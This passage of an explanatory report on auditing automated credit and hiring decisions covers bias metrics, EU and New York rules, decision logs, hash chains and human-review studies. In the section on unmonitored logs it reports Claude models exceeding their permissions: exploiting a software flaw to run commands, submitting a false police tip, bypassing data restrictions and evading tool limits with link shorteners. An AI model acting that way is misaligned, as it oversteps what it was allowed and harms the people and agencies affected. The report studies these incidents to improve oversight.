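The checkout lender needs far more applicants than the analyst, who gets a margin of about three points from 400 people with known outcomes, because only random approvals show which flagged applicants would have repaid. Of 40,000 good payers in a group, about 4,000 are flagged. If the lender randomly approves 1% of flagged applicants, about 40 of those good payers get a loan, which gives the same margin of about three points. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, collecting that many cases takes three weeks, followed by the 90-day wait.

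Selection-rate ratios are also unreliable in small groups. If an employer shortlists 72% of all applicants, a group of 25 with the same chance as everyone else still has about a 6% probability of failing the four-fifths rule. This happens when 14 or fewer of them are shortlisted. Hossain and colleagues set a five-point limit, but their main dataset had only 303 patients, a fifth of them in the validation set. Even if half the patients in the validation set were women, one patient would change the women's rate by about three points.

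Combining small groups gives steadier figures but can hide the group with the problem. Combining several months of data avoids this but delays the warning. For very small groups, an analyst may learn more from reading individual refusals than from any ratio.

### When the lender does not know who belongs to which group

A lender often knows an applicant's sex but seldom their ethnicity. It can ask, but applicants who answer may differ from those who don't. US lenders and regulators have often estimated ethnicity from a person's surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

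BISG multiplies the share of people with a given surname who belong to a group by the share of that group's members who live in a given area. It then scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 30% to group B, but members of B are four times as likely as members of A to live in a particular neighbourhood. The weights are 0.7 × 1 and 0.3 × 4, so a person with that name and address has a 37% chance of belonging to A and a 63% chance of belonging to B. A lender that assigns all such people to B will misclassify more than a third of them.

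These mistakes can hide bias. Suppose a lender approves 56% of minority applicants and 72% of majority applicants, a ratio of 0.78. If the proxy is right for 80% of the people it labels as minority and 95% of those it labels as majority, and its mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, the lender will calculate approval rates of 59.2% and 71.2%. The ratio rises to 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule.

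Mistakes in inferring ethnicity can also make a model look more biased than it is. A method that uses addresses is best at recognising minority members who live where the minority is concentrated. If those neighbourhoods are poorer than average, the lender will mistake part of the effect of income for an effect of ethnicity. Counting the person in the example as 0.63 of a member of B uses more of the information but doesn't solve this problem. The lender can better check the proxy by asking a random sample of applicants for their ethnicity and seeing how often the proxy is wrong, and for whom.

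BISG also needs census figures on ethnicity, which France and Germany, for example, do not collect.

### What EU law allows

Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are among the "special categories" of data that EU law protects most strictly. Sex and age are not, so the lender can compare women with men, or older with younger applicants, under the ordinary data protection rules. An ethnicity inferred from a surname probably counts as special category data too, so the lender is unlikely to avoid the stricter rules by using a proxy.

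In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced the AI Act's earlier provision on sensitive data and bias, which covered only providers of high-risk systems. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* extends the permission to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems. The preamble explains that biases can also arise from what deployers do. Any use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and must meet these conditions:

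- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The firm limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and restricts access to authorised people.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The firm deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The firm records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

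In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked legislators to keep the test of strict necessity and define the scope clearly, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps that test and, for deployers, refers especially to systems whose outputs influence later inputs, as in the loop of refusals and credit enquiries. According to the preamble, the permission should apply before the main duties take effect in December 2027, so that providers can prepare.

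Two of the conditions complicate monitoring. A lender that bought its model can't send applicants' ethnicity to the provider, even though only the provider can repair the model. The provider could instead supply software that runs on the lender's premises and sends back only totals by group. It is also unclear whether an outside auditor under contract counts as another party.

The deletion rule suits a one-time correction better than continuous monitoring. A lender that corrects a bias in March and deletes the data can't tell in September whether the bias has returned, unless it collects the data again and justifies doing so. It could keep the totals for each group, which would at least preserve the earlier result for comparison.

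### Language models that rank job applicants

Employers increasingly use language models to read CVs, and the firms that build these tools often rely on another company's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined such a system with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The software extracts facts from CVs, compares them with the job description, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist for a recruiter to choose from.

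Punzi and colleagues found that the provider of such a tool needs technical information from the language model's developer to comply with the AI Act, but may be unable to get it either before or after launch. The employer then has trouble overseeing a tool that the provider does not fully understand. Punzi and colleagues offer a list of questions for providers and a simplified example of its use, but they have not yet tested the list empirically or measured bias in any model.

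An employer can still test the tool from outside with paired CVs. It submits 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the name from a typical man's to a typical woman's. Suppose the tool shortlists only the man in 60 pairs, only the woman in 30, and gives both the same result in the other 910. If names made no difference, each of the 90 mismatched pairs would be equally likely to favour the man or the woman, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 500 tests. Random variation in a language model's answers adds mismatched pairs, but it should add about as many favouring men as women.

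An employer can test a hiring tool for bias by giving it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This test requires no sensitive data about real applicants, and the employer can repeat it whenever the model changes. But it detects only the effect of the name. A tool that marks people down for career breaks would treat both versions of each CV alike and still disadvantage women, who take more such breaks. The employer therefore also needs selection rates for real applicants. It should save the result of each step, because if the software misreads a foreign diploma at the start, the recruiter may never see that applicant. Recruiters can also introduce their own bias or fail to notice the tool's.

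### New York City's compulsory audits

According to *Null Compliance*, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers an automated employment decision tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different procedure, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one.

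The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss bias among the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top scorers, who include 8% of the men and 4% of the women. The published ratio would be 1.0, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.5.

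The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no comparison of error rates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can exclude certain periods from the data if they disclose this, which could change the result for a model that has drifted. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the law's problems. They work for an auditing firm that sells software for complying with the law.

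For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. The others may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the law required an employer with no published audit to publish one. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University students, so other parts of the job market may differ.

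Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that standard. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report containing two ratios below 0.8. The reports also left out 20% of ratios, as the rules allow when a group makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people.

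Employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case. In April 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results alone, but applicants can still sue.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the responsible city agency's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, DLA Piper reports. The agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where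 appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the agency will enforce its rules more aggressively, with more money and staff under a new commissioner, but this prediction covers the agency's work in general, of which hiring tools are a small part.

### Are weak audits worse than none?

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a poor audit can give false assurance and even excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent. For example, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period when courts had ruled against several of its services. An honest audit can also have little effect. Facebook's civil rights auditors published a severe 89-page report in 2020, but the company promised to adopt only some of their proposals, and nothing obliged it to do more.

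Local Law 144 is open to the same criticism. An employer chooses the auditor, decides whether the law applies and can advertise that it has passed an independent audit, even though the law sets no standard for passing. Applicants who see "audited" may assume that someone has checked whether the tool makes good decisions about people like them.

Even flawed audits give outsiders something to examine. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that the law has increased public information about hiring tools. Other researchers had archived the report that the employer removed, so its two low ratios are still on record. Because the 32 employers had published their audits, the Comptroller's staff could show that the city had missed problems.

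That is a good reason to keep compulsory publication, but it doesn't help with the 373 employers for which the students found no audit. Neither a minimum ratio nor stricter auditors would reveal which of them use a covered tool. A public register of every employer that uses one would let the city see whose audits were missing.

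## Which records make a decision auditable?

New York's published audits consist of ratios. To check a ratio, or to find out why an employer rejected a particular applicant, an auditor needs the underlying records. These must allow the auditor to replay a single decision, test many decisions together, and find out who authorised the rules that produced them.

To rerun a refusal at the checkout lender, the auditor needs the original data, the original model and the version of the software that prepared the data. A record of where each item of data came from lets the auditor check whether that item was accurate.

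To test many decisions, the auditor needs a complete list of them. If 1% of the lender's refusals contain an error, a random sample of 300 refusals has a 95% chance of including at least one of the faulty ones. But if the software drops applications that time out, and most of those come from people with old phones, they will be missing from the list and the auditor will never see them.

Records of authorisation are easy to forget because the software runs without them. Suppose an employee lowers the refusal threshold from 10% to 8% on a Friday morning, to reduce losses before the end of the quarter, and restores it on Monday, after the lender has decided about 600,000 applications. The decision log shows the 8% threshold, but only a separate record of changes can show who chose it and whether they were allowed to.

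### A sample record

In this hypothetical case, the lender refused a shopper in March, and the shopper complained four months later.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision number | 20260314-118243 |
| Time received and answered | 14 March 2026, 18:42:07.310 and 18:42:07.790 UTC |
| Applicant | Pseudonym K58213 (name in a separate store) |
| Input snapshot | €640 camera; account two days old; three credit enquiries in 90 days; one missed phone bill |
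| Data sources | Shop's order message; credit bureau report, with its reference number and time |
| Versions | Data software 3.8; model 7.2, released by the head of credit risk on 20 January |
| Score | 12.0% |
| Threshold | 10%, version 14, approved by the credit committee on 2 February |
| Random approval draw | Not selected (1% chance) |
| Decision | Refusal |
| Reasons given | Missed payment; recent credit enquiries |
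| Human action | None before the refusal |
| Appeal | Complaint on 14 July; on 17 July analyst 22 found that the missed bill belonged to a namesake, and reversed the refusal |
| Outcome | None, because there was no loan |

The analyst's replay gave 12.0% again, so the software had worked as its designers intended. Without the namesake's missed bill, the same model gave 8.3%, which is below the threshold. A successful replay therefore doesn't establish that a decision was right. The analyst found the mistake because the record listed the source of each item. The analyst could also measure the mistake's effect because the lender still had the old model.

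The lender adds the last entries months after the others. It should append them with their own dates and never overwrite the original record, so that an auditor can tell what the lender knew in March from what it learned in July.

Connecting the records is harder than storing them, because the data team, the model's developers, the credit committee and the complaints department usually each have their own system. Storage is rarely an obstacle. At 4 kilobytes per decision, 200,000 decisions a day take up 800 megabytes, or about 146 gigabytes in six months, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Keeping a 50-kilobyte credit report for each of the lender's applicants would add 1.8 terabytes over the same period, about the capacity of one external drive.

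### What the law requires logs to contain

From December 2027, Article 12 of the AI Act will require credit-scoring systems to log events automatically. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It lists none for credit scoring, so a credit log containing only times, versions and scores might satisfy a lenient reading of the article, but it would not have helped the shopper with the namesake.

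Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. The duty covers only logs under the firm's control. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the lender may hold little more than the scores, so its contract should include a right to copies of the logs.

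Six months is a short time to keep logs when a lender waits 90 days or more to learn the outcome of a loan. A shopper who complains in the seventh month may find that the lender has lawfully deleted the log, although Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of such decisions, sets no deadline for asking. Without the older logs, the lender also could not compare this December's applicants with last December's. In the US, Regulation B makes creditors keep consumer applications, and the information they used to judge them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the result. The AI Act makes providers keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market, so an auditor may be able to read how a model worked long after the records of its decisions have been deleted.

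EU rules on trading records are far more exact. A firm that uses high-frequency trading algorithms must store its order records for five years, and its transaction reports must identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision. The firm must also keep its clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time and record times to the microsecond. Investigators need this precision to put events at several firms in order, but two compliant clocks can still differ by up to 200 microseconds, so the order of events closer together than that remains uncertain.

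The AI Act sets no requirement for clock accuracy. The checkout lender doesn't need microsecond accuracy, but its clocks have to agree with each other. If the clock on the server that stores the threshold is two minutes ahead of the clock on the server that logs decisions, an auditor can't tell from the timestamps alone which threshold applied to about 280 applications around each change. Writing the threshold's version into every decision record avoids this problem.

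### Why an explanation is not enough

The reasons the lender gave in March explained the score accurately, since the missed payment had raised it. They did not show that the missed payment was someone else's, or why the lender refuses people at 10% rather than 13%.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that explanations generally have this weakness. Problems often originate outside the model, for example in an organisation's purpose for using it or the assumptions behind its design. Explanations also leave the work of understanding and challenging a model to the people it affects, who often had no real choice about dealing with it.

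Cobbe and colleagues' alternative, reviewability, comes from English administrative law. A court that reviews a government decision looks at the whole process, from before the decision to its consequences. They apply this approach to automated decisions in the public and private sectors, though they don't suggest holding companies to the legal standards for public bodies. An organisation divides its process into stages and decides what to record at each one, including what people did.

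| Stage | What the lender might record |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why it wanted instant decisions, who approved the project and which alternatives they rejected |
| Building and testing | Where the training data came from, which cases the developers left out, and test results by group |
| Making decisions | A record like the one above for each application |
| Effects and investigation | Defaults, complaints and reversals, and what the lender changed as a result |

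The records from commissioning and testing can matter more than any individual score. If the developers excluded applicants with two nationalities from the data because their files were hard to match, the model may score such people badly for years. An auditor could find the cause from a note of the exclusion, but not by replaying the decisions.

Cobbe and colleagues distinguish several ways a process can be opaque. A firm may hide details for commercial reasons, or a model may be too complex for people to follow. They add "unwitting opacity", where nobody thinks to record a relevant step. Software can reduce this last kind. Nirujan and colleagues describe release systems that automatically block a new model if its origins cannot be verified or it misses a required safety threshold. They list evidence worth preserving, such as data sources, training settings, an inventory of software components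 and test results. A program can check that the field for the threshold's justification contains text, but it will probably accept text that gives no reason, such as "as discussed".

Too much information can obscure a decision as much as too little, so recording everything doesn't solve the problem either. A lender that answers the shopper's complaint with 4,000 pages of logs hasn't explained its decision. Which records are useful depends on who is asking. The shopper needs the reasons and a way to correct the data, a court needs the full record of one case, and a regulator needs thousands of cases and the history of changes.

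The argument for reviewability rests on legal reasoning rather than experiments, so it is unclear how much such records improve decisions. Staff may write their notes defensively if they know a court may read them. But the method addresses errors that an explanation of the model would not reveal, and the lender could start with ordinary meeting minutes and version numbers.

### Showing that nobody has changed the log

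An auditor also has to know that the lender did not edit its records after the complaint. One common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and even a slight change to the record produces a different code. The logging software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's code, so every code depends on all the entries before it.

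In a toy version, each record's code is calculated by multiplying the previous code by 37, adding the score in tenths of a percentage point, and keeping the last three digits. For the first record, the previous code is zero. The lender wrongly refuses the second applicant, whose score of 9.0% is below the threshold, and an employee later changes the score to 12.0% to hide the error.

| Entry | Original calculation | Original code | Code after the change |
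|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 7.0%, approval | 37 × 0 + 70 = 70 | 070 | 070 |
| 2: 9.0%, refusal | 37 × 70 + 90 = 2,680 | 680 | 710 |
| 3: 4.0%, approval | 37 × 680 + 40 = 25,200 | 200 | 310 |

If the employee changes only the score, the second entry no longer matches its code. If they also correct that code, the third entry no longer matches. They can recalculate the whole chain, but the final code then becomes 310 instead of 200, and an auditor who received the original final code on the day will notice. Without a copy outside the lender's control, the chain offers little protection against someone who can rewrite all of it. It would be easy to find a second record with the same three-digit code, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are long enough that nobody can do this in practice.

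A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that every event was logged. A chain containing the namesake's missed bill would still be valid. Suppose the shops' systems sent 200,000 applications and a faulty server decided 600 of them without logging them. The lender's 199,400 logged decisions would still form a valid chain. To find the gap, the auditor has to compare the log with an independent count, such as the number of applications the shops' systems sent. Someone then has to account for the missing 600.

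How often the lender sends the outside copy also matters. If it sends the auditor a code every midnight, an employee can alter that day's entries undetected until then. Sending one every minute takes almost no extra resources and reduces the number of decisions open to undetected changes to about 140.

### What defeats a replay

Data change after the decision. In July, the credit bureau removed the missed bill from the shopper's file. If the lender had stored only a link to that file, a replay in August would have given 8.3%, and the refusal in March would have looked like a software fault. The same applies to inputs that the lender calculates, such as a shop's default rate over the last 90 days, which changes every morning. The lender has to store the value it used as well as the formula.

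Vendors retire models, and if one withdraws the language model that a lender uses to sort job descriptions into occupations, nobody can rerun the model to investigate why it classified "runs a food stall" as "casual work". If the lender logged the category, it can still rerun its own credit model on that category. It could also require the vendor to keep old versions available for as long as applicants can bring claims, or choose a model whose weights it can download and keep.

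Even a language model that is still available may not repeat its answer. Logging its settings and the starting number for its random choices helps, but rounding differences between servers can still change an answer. The auditor can then run the description 100 times and compare the answers. If "casual work" comes up 98 times, the original answer was typical. If it comes up 55 times and "self-employed" 45 times, the applicant's recorded occupation depended largely on chance, which is a reason to challenge the decision even if a replay gives the original answer. Deliberate randomness needs a record as well. Without the result of the random approval draw, an auditor who finds a loan to someone with a score of 30% would suspect an error or a favour.

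Agents are harder to replay because they act. Suppose the lender's agent negotiates repayment plans with late payers. It reads the account, looks up the customer's income, offers €30 a month by email and changes the payment schedule. Each step is a tool call, a request from the agent to another program. If the lender keeps only the email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent checked the income or made up the figure.

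Darapaneni and colleagues propose recording "decision–action lineage", a chain from the source data through the agent's inferences, recommendation, decision and action to the effect. Each handoff between agents gets its own entry. Recording the decision and the action separately matters because an agent may decide to offer €30 and then, through a faulty tool call, set the schedule to €300. A log of decisions alone would show only the €30, even as the larger payments came out of the customer's bank account.

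The record of an agent's tool calls should come from the programs that carry them out, since the agent's own summary may be wrong or incomplete. It should include each response as well as each request. If the agent emailed a customer an offer, an auditor can't safely rerun it on live systems, because it would email the customer again. But the auditor can feed it the stored responses and see whether it makes the same offer.

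### When nobody looks at the log

Even a full log is of little use until someone searches it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by the AI developer's Claude models. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

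In one case, Anthropic told a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone matching the description in the area. It left the name and contact fields blank, as Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports.

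Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. The police then found the tip marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026).

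Both organisations therefore had a record from the first day. The police site recorded the form's text but not who sent it, so the police could not have traced it to Anthropic from the form alone. Anthropic could connect the form to its model, but only after finding the case. If agents included an identifier in everything they submit, recipients could report a problem without waiting for the sender to search its files.

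The 81 days also include both the time taken to notice the event and the time taken to report it. These delays have different remedies, so an incident record should give separate dates for the event, its discovery and the notification. Such delays can be expensive for the lender. If its agent agrees 1,000 repayment plans a day and starts to get them wrong, an 81-day delay means it will have agreed 81,000 before anyone tells the customers.

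Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss events that are in the records. In security tests, Claude models had broken into real systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (full logs of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents. The search had left out some transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while assembling files to share with METR, an independent evaluator. It then found a fourth incident, from January, in the omitted transcripts.

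A company that deleted its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, might have had no evidence left to find. The Act's retention rule did not apply to these test transcripts, but the comparison is a good reason to keep logs of an agent's actions for longer. To choose a sensible retention period, an organisation needs to estimate how long its problems usually go unnoticed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken people more than 150,000 hours, so some automation was unavoidable.

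Finding all four known cases is reassuring but weak evidence that the search missed nothing. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. An auditor could also read a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the software did not flag. If a sample of 3,000 contained no incidents, the auditor could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.1%, but that would still allow for as many as 472,000 transcripts with incidents. Random sampling works well for common errors, but rare, serious ones need targeted searches for specific signs, such as a form submitted to an outside website.

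### Privacy and trade secrets

Fuller records reveal more about the people in them. In six months, the lender would collect 36.5 million snapshots of people's purchases, debts and missed bills. An auditor wants as much of this data as possible, kept for as long as possible, but under the GDPR the lender may keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as necessary.

Holding less data can also hide harm. Darapaneni and colleagues found the bias in their loan-servicing log by using guesses about people's sex, which a privacy officer might well have removed as unnecessary.

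One compromise is to keep different data for different periods. The lender could store full records for 25 months, then delete all the input snapshots except a random 1% (2,000 a day). It would keep the score, decision and version numbers for everyone. An auditor could still estimate the overall error rate in later years, but could no longer replay the decisions for 99 in 100 applicants. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the sample would contain only about 20 people a day.

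Pseudonyms and access controls reduce the damage if someone misuses the log. The lender should also record who opens which file, since an auditor may need to find out whether an employee looked up a neighbour's debts.

Deleting an old entry from a hash chain breaks every code after it, so the usual solution is to keep personal data outside the chain. The software combines each snapshot with a long random number, calculates a code from the two and puts only that code in the chain. To delete the snapshot, the lender destroys both it and the random number. The chain remains intact, and without the random number nobody can recover the data by guessing likely values and comparing codes. Deletion unavoidably means that the lender can no longer prove what the snapshot contained.

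Trade secrecy can also limit what people learn about a decision. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system calculated rent subsidies, because the software was another company's intellectual property. In the EU, such a refusal is now harder to justify. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

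This protects the secret from competitors without letting the firm judge its own claim. It works for single disputes, but it is slow, and few people will go to court over a €10 contract. For larger audits, the provider can let an auditor submit test cases and see the scores without seeing the code. The provider could lodge a hash of each model version with the auditor at launch, so that it can't later substitute a better one for inspection. The auditor would still need to check that the lender's live decisions came from that version, for example by replaying a sample from the log.

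Secrecy can also protect third parties. Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites its models had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, and it gave less detail for the same reason. Readers therefore can't check that the impact was minimal. Anthropic did notify each agency involved, so the agencies could check their own records, as the Philadelphia police did. Giving an outside evaluator access can help even before the evaluator reads anything, since Anthropic found its missing transcripts while preparing to give files to METR.

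## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A human reviewer is meant to catch an error before it does harm, while good records help an investigator find it months after the decision. In most of the experiments below, reviewers missed many of the machine's errors and also overruled the machine when it was right.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

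| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misjudged more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. Over the 40 test images, these rates work out to an accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced radiologists and about 71% for very experienced ones, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone.

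*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the system was simulated. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged without one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, avoids this problem by counting as automation bias only cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer.

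In an experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared the images. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these cases less often and more briefly, which may help explain why they missed the AI's errors.

Expert reviewers sometimes resist the machine's bad advice completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing unusual in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers saw nothing unusual in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The study had too few readers for this to be more than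 a hopeful sign.

Explaining the machine's advice may not help reviewers catch its errors. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. One in three recommendations was deliberately wrong. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice, and a clinician's score was the average rating of the drugs they chose.

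| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with a simple explanation based on the patient's history | 0.262 |

Wrong advice made the clinicians significantly worse, while right advice did not significantly improve their performance. Following every recommendation would have produced a score of 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with or without recommendations. They were about as confident after wrong advice as after none, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

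The explanation itself may not have lowered the score. Clinicians who got wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298, and the margin of error for that figure overlaps widely with the one for 0.262. Jacobs and colleagues also presented each recommendation as the work of a different model, so the clinicians, unlike those in a real clinic, had no chance to learn which models to trust.

Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning were less accurate, because they ignored correct advice as well as wrong advice. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

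### Professionals who ignore good advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found the same reluctance in hiring and lending. They recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, each of whom chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier either added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

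One group of professionals decided without a model. A second group saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality. A third saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed the biased model as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following their model, whether it was biased or fair.

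This weak influence still changed whom participants chose. Participants who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the biased model it became a preference for men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Participants probably weakened the biased model's effect by following it so loosely, but they weakened the fair model's effect just as much.

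Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. In interviews with 13 of the participants, they also found that people put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm. Loan officers with real customers might behave differently, because the choices in the study had small stakes and adding up numbers for five minutes is not much like doing a job.

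*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment covered only mistakes people make by following a machine, not their failure to notice something the machine missed.

### Where reviewers do better

Some of the bias in these experiments may come from participants who have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. When studies with experts on realistic tasks did find bias, it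 was much weaker.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A lender whose software lets reviewers accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason for every override should expect fewer overrides, whether or not the model is right.

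Staff at a child-welfare hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and in most cases they overrode it appropriately. In particular, they avoided dismissing reports when the score understated the danger. Racial and socioeconomic disparities were about the same as before the tool was introduced, but smaller than if the tool had decided alone. The staff achieved this by using information beyond the score.

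An analyst at the checkout lender is in a weaker position. If they see only the data that went into the model, they have little basis for making a better decision. The analyst who reversed the decision to refuse the camera buyer had new information, because the complaint led to the discovery that the missed bill belonged to someone else with the same name.

### Why rare errors defeat review

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 2% of the right ones. The reviewer fixes 6 errors but creates about 20 (2% of 990), so the number of wrong decisions rises from 10 to about 24.

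This reviewer isn't careless. They leave 98% of the right decisions alone and catch most of the wrong ones. The trouble is that there are 99 times as many right decisions to spoil as wrong ones to fix. If p is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer corrects and r the share of right decisions they reverse, review reduces the number of errors only if:

p × c > (1 − p) × r

With c at 60% and r at 2%, this requires an error rate above 3.2%.

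| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Errors fixed | Errors created | Wrong decisions after review |
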